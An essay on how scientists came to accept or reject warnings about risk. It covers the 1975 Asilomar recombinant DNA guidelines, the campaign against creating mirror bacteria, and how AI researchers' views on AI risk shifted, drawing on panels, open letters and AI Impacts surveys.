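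The show of hands overstates how far the scientists agreed about the danger. Anderson voted yes, but later explained that he hadn't had time to consider all the issues and so couldn't be completely negative. According to a book cited by Grace, which is based on claims by Cohen and Boyer, the atmosphere was so unpleasant that people were afraid to vote as they believed. In a 2015 remark quoted by AI Impacts, Berg said that even the members of his organising committee had privately thought there was probably "little or no risk", but that nobody could say the risk was zero. Most of them had therefore changed their behaviour much more than their beliefs.

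### Rules a sceptic could accept

The Asilomar statement matched precautions to the suspected hazard of each experiment. It set four levels of precaution and recommended postponing the most hazardous experiments, such as those with highly dangerous organisms or toxin genes. The precautions combined physical containment, which used equipment and procedures to keep organisms inside the laboratory, with biological containment, which made escaped organisms unlikely to survive.

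If the laboratory's containment and the weakened strain fail independently, their probabilities of failure multiply. Suppose that an organism has a 1 in 100 chance of escaping in a given year, and that an escaped organism of a weakened strain has a 1 in 10,000 chance of surviving. The combined risk is then one in a million. These numbers are invented, but they show why a weakened strain could make an expensive sealed laboratory less necessary. Grace notes that the strain developed for this purpose proved hardier than its makers thought. If it survived 100 times as often as they expected, the combined risk in this example would rise to 1 in 10,000.

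Sceptics could accept a graded scheme because it ended the pause and let most work resume. Someone who thought the scientists had overrated a particular hazard could argue for moving that experiment down a level without rejecting the whole system. Such arguments were common. One panel wanted to put every "shotgun" experiment, in which researchers clone random pieces of an animal's DNA, in the highest class. This dismayed those who would have had to find space in the few high-security laboratories.

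Everyone also expected the rules to change as evidence came in. A new NIH committee adopted the statement as interim rules the day after the Asilomar meeting closed, and full guidelines followed in June 1976. In 1977 a conference at Falmouth, Massachusetts, concluded that the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli* was not at serious risk of becoming a dangerous germ. Some scientists had argued at Asilomar that the strain was harmless, but the participants had moved too fast to absorb their evidence. The NIH substantially relaxed the guidelines from the end of 1978.

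Compliance with the guidelines was widespread but imperfect. Researchers who depended on NIH grants had little choice, and Grace reports that companies followed the rules voluntarily, often more strictly than universities did. But Yi reports that scientists at UCSF broke them during the race to clone the insulin gene. Earlier, when Lewis began sharing hybrid viruses that he considered hazardous, he had recipients sign an agreement on precautions, and some failed to keep it.

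### What the pause changed

Berg wrote in 2004 that scientists had done hundreds of millions of recombinant DNA experiments with no documented harm to public health. The pause therefore can't be credited with averting a disaster. Fredrickson argues that people shouldn't judge the decisions of 1975 by this record, since nobody had it then. That is fair to the scientists, whose caution may have been reasonable given what they knew.

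The precautions might not have worked against a real danger. Grace imagines that organisms escape about once a month and that the rules halve the chance of an outbreak. If the organism causes a stomach ache, the rules halve the harm, but if it destroys civilisation, they delay the disaster by about a month. Grace is also unsure whether the scientists would have shut down a large area of research if it had looked more dangerous. Many of them wanted to continue their experiments and keep outside regulators away, and a significant minority thought that nobody should ever restrict science.

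Some benefits didn't depend on the danger being real. Researchers had been moving into the field from chemistry and physics with little training in handling microbes, and many sucked up cultures by mouth through a glass tube plugged with cotton. Berg has called better laboratory safety one of Asilomar's most important results.

Scientists also kept much of their control over the rules. The US Congress considered several bills but was too divided to pass any, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*. A less flattering reason for the loss of interest in a ban, Berg told Grace's readers, was that people had begun to see commercial prospects.

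Biologists were unusually easy to persuade in the early 1970s. The field was small, and one agency paid for most of the American research. The Vietnam War and the memory of the atomic bomb had made scientists think about their responsibilities, and David Baltimore, one of the organisers, linked his own concern to that climate. Pollack and Singer deserve credit for speaking up, but the same arguments might have failed in a larger or less anxious profession.

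### Who decided, and what they left out

Berg chose the scientists who came to Asilomar, and the organisers deliberately kept biological weapons and the social effects of genetic engineering off the agenda, although one of the meeting's own working groups had wanted a treaty to ban military uses. Berg defends the omission by saying that those problems were still far off, while the experiments were about to happen. He and Baltimore both think the meeting succeeded because it stuck to scientific questions. They are probably right about how the scientists reached agreement in four days, but by the time the neglected questions became urgent, the technology had users and investors.

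The public was not represented at the meeting. Reporters could attend if they published nothing until it was over. A group called Science for the People argued in an open letter that molecular biologists could not regulate the work wisely on their own, and asked for the pause to continue until the public had a say. The participants received copies of the letter but did not formally discuss it. Sheldon Krimsky, who wrote a history of the controversy, thought the organisers should have sought out specialists in infectious disease and groups concerned with workers' health. He admitted that they might then have lost control of the discussion. Anderson, who called the participants "a bunch of innocents abroad", made a similar complaint about expertise.

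The public had its say later, through local government. On the evening the NIH announced its guidelines, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a hearing on research at Harvard and MIT. As Issues in Science and Technology recounts, a local review board then met twice a week through the autumn, and the city passed its own ordinance in February 1977. The ordinance required a biohazards committee and regular inspections, which went beyond both the federal rules and what the scientists at Asilomar had asked for. Research in the area still flourished, and Scheffler (2025) argues in *Asilomar Goes Underground* that local regulation of this kind helped the Boston area's biotechnology industry to operate.

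Historians re-examined Asilomar for its fiftieth anniversary in 2025, when a new meeting there also produced a statement on mirror life. They were more interested in what went on around the vote than in the vote itself. In *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, Cassata and de Chadarevian (2025) point to the European Molecular Biology Organization's role in shaping guidelines in America as well as Europe. In *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, Imperiale and Casadevall (2025) discuss the 1975 meeting alongside the Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect a month later. Through that treaty, governments separately addressed part of what the scientists had left out.

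People have often proposed another Asilomar for later disputes, including those over gene editing and influenza research. Berg doubted that the model would work for them. In 1975 the scientists doing the work had raised the alarm themselves, and they settled the matter before opponents had time to organise. Disputes over embryonic stem cells or modified crops involve money as well as religious and ethical conflicts that no expert panel can resolve. Berg advised publicly funded scientists to find common ground with the public before commercial interests become involved. Yi's history suggests that this leaves little time, since Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, in the middle of the pause.

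## How did biologists who wanted to build mirror life come to oppose it?

The biologists who wanted to build mirror life turned against it when specialists in immunity and ecology helped them work out what it might do outside a laboratory. Mirror life was still at least a decade away by most estimates, and no company depended on it. Berg had advised scientists to settle such matters before commercial interests became involved.

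Many of the molecules in living things are chiral, meaning they could exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a pair of hands. Every known organism builds its proteins from left-handed parts and its DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout.

Immune systems recognise bacteria mostly by the shapes of their molecules, and might not recognise the mirror-image shapes. The viruses that keep bacteria in check could not infect mirror bacteria, because they reproduce using their host's machinery. Mirror bacteria would find less to eat, since most nutrients are chiral too, but even a slowly dividing population grows if its cells divide faster than they die. The fear is that mirror bacteria would spread through soil, water and the bodies of people, animals and plants, with very little to kill them. McCarty and Moorhouse calculate in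 *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* that if one cell's descendants increased by 10% a day, they would outnumber all the bacteria on Earth in about two years. That assumes they never run short of food, which the doubters think they would.

### A warning nobody followed up

In 1992 three researchers at the Scripps Research Institute in California made an HIV protein in both natural and mirror-image forms. James Brewster and Michael Laskowski, chemists at Purdue University, wrote in response that mirror life ought to work as well as ordinary life. They added that if it escaped, it would have "a built-in immunity to attack from 'normal' life". They advised anyone planning to build it to consider this in detail first, and to expect trouble from the public, politicians and other scientists.

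The letter had no visible effect. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist who later took up the same worry, told the science writer Stephen Ornes that synthetic biologists did not seriously weigh the threat because a mirror microbe seemed so far beyond what chemists could make (Ornes, 2026, *No one’s sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*).

Some enthusiasts thought mirror organisms would be safe because they would be isolated from natural life. According to *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life*, the geneticist George Church and the writer Ed Regis suggested in their book *Regenesis* that mirror life could serve as a self-contained system for experiments, because it would not interact with other organisms. Brewster and Laskowski had already recognised that natural life couldn't stop a mirror organism if it couldn't affect one.

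### The 2019 workshop and its grant

In February 2019 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) gathered synthetic biologists and ethicists in Virginia to think of ambitious projects it might fund. They settled on mirror bacteria. The body breaks down mirror-image molecules slowly, so mirror bacteria might be able to produce long-lasting drugs. Building them would also test how well biologists understood life.

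John Glass, who leads synthetic biology at the J. Craig Venter Institute in California, told a panel that none of the 80 or 90 people at an earlier workshop had thought building mirror life was a bad idea. DeMarco (2025), in *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth*, quotes him and dates the workshop to 2018, the year the NSF issued its call for proposals. Ornes puts attendance at about 30, but both accounts describe general enthusiasm. Glass told Ornes that nobody there was an immunologist or a specialist in infectious disease. He thought he came closest, because he worked with dangerous bacteria, but he didn't study how they caused infections.

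The reported size of the grant that followed depends on whether the figure covers the whole team. *Researchers ‘Handed’ $4M to Boot-Up Mirror Cell Synthesis*, a university announcement by Dillon from December 2019, gives $4 million over four years for researchers at several universities. McCarty and Moorhouse give $3 million. That lower figure probably comes from the NSF's record, a copy of which on Grantome lists $2,814,014 for the University of California San Diego. The other $1.2 million or so presumably went to partner universities as separate awards.

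The project was supposed to look for dangers. The NSF wanted a bioethics researcher in every group, the team promised to assess "the risks and rewards of mirror life", and a sociologist was to lead an advisory panel on ethics. Yet in March 2023, a few months before the San Diego award ended, one of the team's leaders, Farren Isaacs of Yale, presented a mirror cell as the long-term vision. He described a mirror system that could coexist with the natural world while barely interacting with it, according to the National Academies' *Reflections on the National Science Foundation's Understanding the Rules of Life Program* (2023). Ethicists could not weigh the danger until somebody described it, which was hard to do without knowing how immune systems detect bacteria.

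### A funder asks the question

The question came from outside the field. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a large American grant-maker, had been compiling research on catastrophic biological risks since about 2016, and someone on its biosecurity staff suggested looking at mirror life. In 2019, the year of the NSF workshop, Open Philanthropy began funding Kevin Esvelt of the MIT Media Lab to study biosecurity, including mirror life.

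Esvelt was used to worrying about his own inventions. In 2013 he had pioneered a way of spreading a genetic change through an entire wild population, and then argued against anyone using it for profit until there were proper safeguards. The more he read about immunity and about how microbes compete and get eaten, the more he feared that nothing would stop a mirror organism. But he wasn't an expert in all these subjects, so he began calling people who were.

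One evening in February 2022, he described his concerns to Relman at a restaurant outside Washington, hoping Relman would find a mistake. Relman couldn't, so he consulted ecologists, immunologists and other microbiologists he knew well, hoping one of them would. None did, and Relman told Ornes that "something about it was new to every person".

The argument was new to all the specialists Relman consulted, so none had an answer ready. Their failure to refute it is therefore limited evidence that it was right, because an immunologist who can't fault an argument on first hearing has not tested it. The consultations were better evidence that no specialist had already dismissed the danger for a good reason. Each specialist knew part of the subject, like the chemists and physicists who puzzled over uranium in the 1930s.

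The scientists kept these early conversations private. Relman has said they didn't want to be alarmist or sound like cranks, which fits well with Huw Price's account of the fear of losing standing. Speaking to one colleague at a time let people consider a strange idea without others watching, and hearing it from Relman, an established microbiologist, was less risky for them than hearing it from a stranger.

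### Trying to prove it wrong

Relman then worked with Jack Szostak, a Nobel laureate at the University of Chicago, and a growing group of specialists. From late 2023 into early 2024, they presented experts with the claim that mirror cells would threaten human existence and asked them to refute it. Several of those experts had reason to hope for a refutation, since it would have let them continue their work.

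Szostak at first doubted that a mirror bacterium could cause disease. He told Marshall (2025), in *The story of mirror life*, that he had thought of causing disease as "a highly evolved state". Natural germs have specialised mechanisms for evading a host's defences, many of which depend on chiral molecules. He and his colleagues concluded that a mirror bacterium might not need these mechanisms, because the host's defences might be unable to detect it.

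Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, shared in the 2019 grant. She says she changed her mind gradually and was embarrassed not to have raised the risk herself. She now compares mirror life to the tortoise that beats the hare. It would not be the fastest or fittest organism, but it would keep copying itself. Zadeh points out in *The Doomsday Organism* that mirror molecules had attracted the team because they resist being broken down in the body, and that the same resistance made a mirror organism dangerous.

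Glass changed his mind after Relman and James Wagstaff, a structural biologist at Open Philanthropy, visited him in early 2024 and went through the arguments and counterarguments with him. "At first I thought, This can't be real," he told Ornes. He was persuaded by seeing how his field's progress on synthetic cells fitted with chemists' progress in making ever-larger mirror molecules. The chemists and biologists had been unaware of how far each other had got. He realised that much of his work over twenty years might have been preparing the way for a catastrophe.

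Timothy Hand, an immunologist at the University of Pittsburgh, had no mirror-life project of his own. When he heard about the idea in 2024, he objected that mammals can make antibodies against a molecule of any shape, so a mirror image shouldn't matter. But before the body makes antibodies, other immune cells usually have to detect the invader, seize it and break up its proteins. The molecules that do this are chiral, so they may not work on a mirror bacterium. Hand concluded that the immune response could fail well before the body made antibodies.

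Some experimental evidence supports him. McCarty and Moorhouse report that mice injected with mirror-image proteins made no detectable antibodies, though they did make antibodies against the ordinary versions. People born with certain defects in immune detection suffer severe bacterial infections, and about 40% of those with one group of defects die before adulthood despite modern treatment. These cases show how dangerous failed detection is, but not that mirror bacteria could grow in a human body, because the bacteria infecting these patients are ordinary ones that can use ordinary nutrients.

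Two former supporters of the research wrote in The Scientist's *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn* that they changed their minds when they learned how deadly mirror bacteria might be in the wild. They still thought making mirror bacteria would be impressive engineering. They kept their values but changed a belief about biology, which is easier to ask of a scientist than giving up an interest in discovery.

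### Telling governments before the public

The group spent the second half of 2024 writing a 299-page technical report and a short article for the journal *Science*, both published on 12 December. The article, *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), had 38 authors, including Church, Glass, Relman and Szostak. Two of the authors were Nobel laureates and 16 were members of national academies. They wrote that mirror organisms "should not be created" unless compelling evidence emerged that they would be safe. They also said that such a small group shouldn't decide how to govern the research, and asked other scientists to look for errors.

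Before publication they briefed the White House, American defence and intelligence officials, the NSF, the National Institutes of Health, the United Nations, the British and Singaporean governments and research funders in Brazil. They reached the Chinese government indirectly. "We were trying to not blindside anybody," Glass told Ornes. A few weeks before publication he also confidentially briefed a committee of synthetic biologists from universities, industry and government. The bioethicist Laurie Zoloth, who had never seen him really worried before, told Zadeh that she was horrified. The French physicists, by contrast, first heard of the 1939 secrecy plan from a cable and had days to decide what they thought of it.

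The public took little notice. In October 2025 Zadeh attended a panel on mirror life at a large synthetic biology competition in Paris, where the chair polled the audience. About a third had read about it extensively, and most had heard little or nothing about it.

### What people did differently

The clearest change is that scientists gave up the long-term goal of creating a mirror organism. Adamala, Isaacs, Devaraj and other members of the 2019 team signed the Science article, as did Michael Kay of the University of Utah, whose laboratory had hoped eventually to help create one. The San Diego award had already ended in August 2023, so the team did not have to give up a current grant.

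The claim that all such research has now stopped comes from the campaign's authors. They know the field well, but they also want funders and governments to believe that scientists agree. Glass told Smithsonian Magazine (2025) that "pretty much everybody agrees" mirror life would be bad, but his remark is about opinions and isn't evidence of what laboratories in other countries are doing.

Institutions have responded as follows:

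- The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and other philanthropic funders announced that they would not pay for research leading to a mirror microbe.
- In February 2025 the fiftieth-anniversary meeting at Asilomar produced a statement against creating mirror life, which nearly 100 people signed.
- UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror cells in 2025.
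- In March 2026 the scientific advisory board of the UN Secretary-General published a brief on the risks and called for clear limits on research.
- In July 2026 RAND, an American research institute, proposed a strategy to prevent anyone anywhere from creating mirror life.
- On 28 September 2026 scientists and regulators met at the National University of Singapore to discuss the risks and how to govern the research.

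The last two come from a Russian-language news report, KZ24's *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, which doesn't say what the Singapore meeting decided. UNESCO's recommendation has no legal force, and only the funders' refusals withhold anything from a researcher. One of those funders, the Sloan Foundation, has ties to the campaign, since it helps pay for the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which the scientists set up to study and publicise the risk. Filippa Lentzos, who studies biosecurity at King's College London, told Zadeh that a halt needs "something with teeth", and that the big funders and scientific publishers are the ones able to provide it. She noted that when the United States lifted its pause on some dangerous virus research in 2017, a number of papers appeared at once, as if the work had continued in the background.

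The NSF once funded a team that hoped to build a mirror cell. Seven years later, it has awarded the University of New Mexico $400,000 to study how genetic molecules with mixed handedness behave in ordinary biological processes. One stated aim of the research is to improve understanding of the threat from mirror life.

The campaign had only about ten people working full time on the subject in late 2025, according to Smith, the biologist who directs the fund. He had been sceptical when he first heard of mirror bacteria, but two weeks later he left his other work to join the campaign.

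### The case for doubt

Andrew Ellington, a synthetic biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, thinks mirror bacteria would do badly outside a laboratory. He says in Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* that they would be at "a gross competitive disadvantage". He compares them to a person transported to a world where every molecule was reversed, who would struggle to find digestible food while competing with native creatures.

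Ellington's objection concerns how fast mirror bacteria would divide, while the paper's argument rests mainly on how slowly they would die. Sebastian Oehm, a co-author, answers that some common nutrients have no handedness and would support slow growth. Ellington and the paper could both be right, because whether a mirror population spreads depends on both rates. A population that grew by 5% a day and lost 1% would spread, but with those rates reversed it would disappear. Nobody has measured either rate, because the organism doesn't exist.

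Szostak accepts that the first mirror bacterium would probably be "quite crippled", but adds that a team able to build one could probably also make a hardier one. That is plausible, but it requires someone with a reason to strengthen the organism, rather than just an accident with a feeble one. Markus Schmidt, who studies the safety of synthetic biology in Vienna, told Marshall that a responsible team could also combine several safeguards, such as making the cell depend on a nutrient not found in nature, but Glass regards perfect containment as a myth.

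Other doubters point to glycans, carbohydrates found on the surface of cells. Natural glycans come in both left- and right-handed forms, even on germs, and the immune system can recognise both. If that ability is general, the immune system might detect a mirror bacterium much more easily than feared. McCarty and Moorhouse accept that some of the molecules that alert the immune system are not chiral, but say that these may not be enough to provoke an adequate response. Critics have asked for experiments that expose immune cells to individual mirror molecules, which would not require making an organism. A good result from these experiments would narrow the disagreement more than another statement signed by experts.

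Kathleen Vogel of Arizona State University told Marshall that mirror bacteria might die in the environment. She also said they would probably be hard to use as a weapon, since even governments with ample money and expertise struggled to make biological weapons. British scientific advisers have noted that a mirror structure might help a bacterium avoid immune defences but interfere with some of the ways bacteria infect cells.

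Alexander Titus, a member of a US commission on biotechnology, thinks mirror life gets too much priority. He told Zadeh that it distracts from real, measurable biological threats, and that the warnings are starting to resemble "the boy who cried wolf". Ellington ranks it about 382nd on his list of dangers to humanity. Zadeh links part of this disagreement to the funder's philosophy. Coefficient Giving is close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money to where it does the most good. Some effective altruists give great weight to people who might live in the distant future, so for them even a very unlikely catastrophe can outweigh present suffering. This may explain why Open Philanthropy asked the question when others hadn't, but not why immunologists found the answer alarming. The argument in the Science article doesn't depend on giving great weight to the distant future.

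Ting Zhu, whose laboratory at Westlake University in China makes mirror-image molecules, says that mirror organisms are "far beyond the reach of present-day science". He did not co-write the Science article. In September 2025 he published a commentary in Nature, listed in *Mirror Life* (2025), on whether research in mirror-image molecular biology should stop. He warned against letting anxiety obscure how much remains unknown, and he thinks it is too early for a broad moratorium on research that may lead to medicines.

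The weakest reason to dismiss the risk is that mirror life is far off. Most of the scientists involved expect mirror bacteria to be feasible in 10 to 30 years, though Marshall found estimates of up to 50 years and Church thinks it could happen much sooner. In early 2025 Schmidt said that nobody had come close to creating a cell from scratch, but in July 2026 Adamala's team announced a synthetic cell of ordinary handedness that feeds, grows and divides. Zimmer and Hernandez (2026) report that it is not fully alive, since it can't make its own protein-building machinery and stops working after five to ten generations. Still, it suggests that "decades away" may be a poor reason to put off the discussion.

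Esvelt says nobody has made a meaningful attempt to refute the claim that mirror life could wipe out everything. That would be stronger evidence if people could test the claim directly, but the decisive experiment would be to release the organism, so the claim could go unrefuted for years even if it were false. "Confronting risks of mirror life" places the burden of proof on anyone who wants to build a mirror organism. This is a sensible way to act under uncertainty when the benefit is small, but it doesn't show how likely the danger is.

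### The dispute over mirror ribosomes

The agreement is much weaker for mirror-image ribosomes than for mirror organisms. Ribosomes are the structures in every cell that assemble proteins, and Zhu has worked towards a mirror-image version for a decade. In 2025 he wrote that his laboratory was still years away from making one. He says it could produce mirror-image drugs more efficiently than chemists can, and he sees a fundamental gap between such a tool and a living cell.

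Adamala and others would stop short of building a mirror ribosome, because they think the path from there to an organism would be fairly straightforward. Glass told Zadeh that a mirror ribosome would change the estimate of 10 to 30 years. Zhu has an interest in continuing the research, but he also knows better than almost anyone how hard it is.

People who agree that nobody should build a mirror organism can consistently disagree about whether to build a mirror ribosome. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a mirror organism would bring 1 unit of benefit and that a catastrophe would do 10,000 units of harm. Building the organism is then a mistake if the chance of catastrophe is above 1 in 10,000, so someone who thinks a catastrophe is unlikely can support the same ban as an immunologist who fears one. Suppose also that a mirror ribosome would bring 10 units of benefit, but would raise the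 chance that somebody builds the organism by 5 percentage points. If *p* is the chance that the organism would cause a catastrophe, the expected harm from the ribosome is 0.05 × *p* × 10,000, or 500*p*, which exceeds the benefit only when *p* is above 2%. Someone who puts *p* at 1% should therefore oppose the organism and allow the ribosome, while someone who puts it at 50% should oppose both.

To settle the matter, the two sides would have to agree on how much a mirror ribosome would help medicine and how much it would shorten the path to a mirror organism. Zhu also wants guidelines for all synthetic molecules and organisms with unnatural parts, because some that aren't mirror-image may be dangerous too. Schmidt similarly argues for better ways to contain all modified organisms. Either approach would place more demands on synthetic biologists in general and single out Zhu's laboratory less.

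### How much depended on an easy target

Mirror life was unusually easy to give up. Everyone Marshall consulted thought its benefits were small or non-existent. Szostak saw little gain in using mirror bacteria to produce drugs, because chemists are already good at making mirror molecules. Smith says that creating mirror life might cost $500 million to $1 billion, and that no strong economic interest is pushing for it. Its supporters also had substitutes, as aerosol manufacturers did when they gave up CFCs. Chemists could go on making mirror molecules for drugs, and Adamala could still try to understand life by building a cell of ordinary handedness. However, progress on such cells would also make a mirror cell easier to build.

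Lentzos praised the scientists for speaking up "really far upstream", before careers and large sums of money depended on the outcome. The dispute over ribosomes supports her view. The arguments that persuaded Adamala and Glass have not persuaded Zhu, whose laboratory has spent ten years on the work and expects medicines from it. McCarty and Moorhouse admit that "we got lucky", because preventing mirror life doesn't require blocking a whole field or a hugely valuable technology. Moorhouse had support from the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund while researching the article, so the admission comes from the campaign's own side.

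Building mirror life was an easy goal to oppose because it was distant and uncommercial, but that was not enough to turn biologists against it. The goal was just as uncommercial in 1992, and even more distant, when Brewster and Laskowski's warning had no effect. It was still distant and uncommercial in 2019, when a roomful of biologists wanted to pursue it. By 2022, chemists and synthetic biologists had made enough progress that the danger seemed less theoretical. A funder had also paid someone to spend years on the question, and he took it to a microbiologist whose colleagues would listen.

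Nobody would have built a mirror bacterium by 2026 anyway, so the persuasion has not yet changed what exists. Its effect will depend on which projects funders refuse and which subjects students avoid over the next few decades. Someone else might have warned of the danger as the technology came closer, since two chemists had the basic idea as soon as they read about a mirror protein. But 27 years then passed before anyone paid for a proper investigation.

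## Has the long argument over AI risk changed what AI researchers do?

The argument over AI risk helped create a research field and changed many careers, but it hasn't stopped companies from building ever more powerful systems. The leading companies paused some of that work only in 2026, after trouble with their own systems. Mirror life was a distant side project for the biologists who gave it up, whereas critics of AI were asking researchers to restrain the main goal of their field. By the time many researchers took the danger seriously, an industry depended on that goal.

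### The 2009 panel and its reassurance

In 2008 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher and president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), set up a panel on the long-term future of AI. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 members, including Andrew Ng and Oren Etzioni, who later became prominent sceptics. The panel met in February 2009 at Asilomar, where the biologists had met in 1975.

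In *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, Horvitz and Selman (2009) reported that the panel doubted there would be an "intelligence explosion", in which computers design computers more intelligent than themselves, or a large-scale loss of control over intelligent systems. The panel suggested telling the public that such outcomes were unlikely and explaining why scientists felt comfortable.

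The report never set out those reasons, though it mentioned that AI scientists found the field's progress somewhat disappointing. Some panellists also wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion", which suggests that the panel had not examined the idea closely enough to reject it. Landau had at least named the discovery that would change his mind about nuclear energy. The panel was more alert to misuse, warning that criminals or hostile governments might use AI to make better computer viruses and recommending defensive research before anyone tried.

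Bart Selman, the panel's other chair, later wrote in slides titled *Intelligence Explosion* that its members had felt no urgency because the warnings came from outside AI and seemed alarmist. Five years after the panel, by his account, a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their view, mainly because machine perception was finally starting to work.

The panel also led to a standing study called AI100, which *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014) traces to the 2009 discussions. AI100 produced the report that said superhuman robots were probably not even possible, the claim for which Stuart Russell could find no argument. Ten years later, AI100's third report concluded that risks once seen as pure science fiction "are now emerging", according to *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream* (Smith, 2026).

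### A letter that sceptics could sign

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a new organisation concerned with risks from powerful technologies, held a conference in Puerto Rico for AI researchers and people worried about AI. By the institute's own account, in *2015 a year in review*, few AI researchers were thinking about safety beforehand, and essentially everyone had signed an open letter by the end of the conference. The Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research group, counted more than 5,000 signatories, including researchers at Google DeepMind and Facebook. Daniel Dewey, a member of the Oxford group, had helped Russell and the physicist Max Tegmark draft the letter.

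The letter called for research to make AI robust and beneficial. Yann LeCun signed it, although he didn't expect machines to develop a drive for self-preservation. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who would warn publicly about AI's dangers eight years later, also signed. The signatures show that safety research had become respectable, but they can't be used to count the researchers who feared extinction, because someone without that fear could still want reliable systems.

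That respectability brought in money from Elon Musk, who attended the conference and gave the institute $10 million for safety research. "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important," he said in Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015), adding that he agreed with them. Musk had already called AI a grave danger in 2014, so he might have paid for research without the letter.

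The institute's *Summer 2015 Newsletter* (2015) announced about $7 million in grants to 37 research teams, an average of roughly $190,000 each. The money came from Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project, the grant-maker that later funded the work on mirror life. Two of the recipients, Thomas Dietterich and Manuela Veloso, had sat on the 2009 panel. Here persuasion led to some action, since experts endorsed a subject, a funder responded and researchers started projects. Open Philanthropy called the grants an important step for a "nascent" field, though as a co-funder it had an interest in saying so.

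The institute held a second meeting at Asilomar in January 2017. It produced 23 principles, which included avoiding a race that cuts corners on safety and strictly controlling AI systems that improve themselves. The signatories included Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI. But the principles contained no tests, and nobody had the job of checking compliance, whereas a funder had enforced the recombinant DNA guidelines.

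### Argument or evidence?

Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies today's AI systems, left Google in May 2023 so he could speak freely about the dangers. He told the New York Times that he had once thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, and no longer thought so. He explained to MIT Technology Review that he had spent decades trying to make computers learn more like brains, and had come to suspect that the computers already had the better method, because many copies of one model can each learn something different and share it immediately, which people can't do.

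Hinton had been gloomy about AI long before that. In 2015 he told the New Yorker that he expected human-level machines no sooner than 2070 and thought political systems would use them to terrorise people. When the reporter asked why he carried on with the research, he answered that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". By 2023, because of the models, he expected human-level machines much sooner and had a new reason to doubt that people would stay in control.

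Bengio also knew the argument years before he acted on it. In 2019 he recommended Russell's book on the problem of controlling AI as essential reading, in a promotional quote for the publisher. Yet until OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, he too thought such abilities were decades away. He then turned his research towards safety, and in 2025 he founded a non-profit laboratory, LawZero, to pursue it. He also chairs the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an international review of the evidence whose secretariat is split between Mila, the Quebec institute he founded, and the UK government's AI Security Institute.

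Hinton and Bengio therefore heard the argument years before they changed course, and both say the models changed their minds. But the models can't be the whole explanation, because LeCun saw the same ones and remained unconvinced. Hinton and Bengio already knew an argument about what rapid progress would mean. Without it, they might have seen ChatGPT as just an impressive product. Brewster and Laskowski's warning about mirror life likewise had no effect until the technology advanced.

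In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published a letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for six months. Bengio signed it, but no leading company stopped. In May the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement calling the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

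The second statement did not call for any specific action. The Center for AI Safety says it kept the statement short because people can find it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks. That is a sensible answer to what Huw Price calls a reputation trap, since agreeing with Hinton, Bengio and three chief executives poses little risk to anyone's reputation. The statement also let the executives endorse a warning about their own products while continuing to build them.

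### What the surveys show

AI Impacts, the research group led by Katja Grace, has run four surveys of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences and in leading journals. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* introduces the latest survey, which the group ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026. In one question, the group asks when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The dates below are the years by which researchers collectively gave this a 50% chance.

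| Survey | Respondents | Even chance of such machines by | Want more AI safety research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 49% |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 69% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 70% |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 72% |

Support for safety research rose before the expected date moved. By the 2022 survey, taken that summer, a few months before ChatGPT, support had risen by 20 percentage points, while the date had barely changed. After ChatGPT, the date came forward by 12 years in a single survey, and support hardly changed. This fits the idea that argument and funding made safety a respectable subject and that the models then made it seem urgent. But AI also improved a great deal between 2016 and 2022, so argument can't explain all of the earlier rise.

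Researchers' estimates of the danger rose later still. In 2016 and 2022 their median estimate of the chance that advanced AI would turn out extremely badly, for example by causing human extinction, was 5%. In 2023 the median for a slightly different question, about extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, was also 5%. By the end of 2024 it was 10%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the survey. The mean was higher, at 18%, because about a quarter of respondents put the chance at 25% or more.

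When AI Impacts asked about automating every occupation, instead of every task, the date was 2098, 56 years later. The two questions are close in meaning, and AI Impacts can't fully explain the gap, so the answers are much better evidence of a change in opinion than of when anything will happen. An earlier survey also makes the trend less clear. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) found a median of 2040 to 2050 for an even chance of "high-level machine intelligence", about the same as the 2024 figure, but it used a definition that was easier to meet and surveyed different groups of people.

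Only about 10% of the people AI Impacts invited in 2024 responded. If none of the rest would have put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more, the share who did would fall from 51% of respondents to about 5% of everyone invited. Nobody believes that, but the survey can't rule it out. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported similar doubts about the 2023 survey, and Grace has defended the method in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. AI Impacts found that most kinds of researcher answered the 2023 survey at similar rates, which is reassuring about the mix of people who took part, but the opinions of non-respondents remain unknown.

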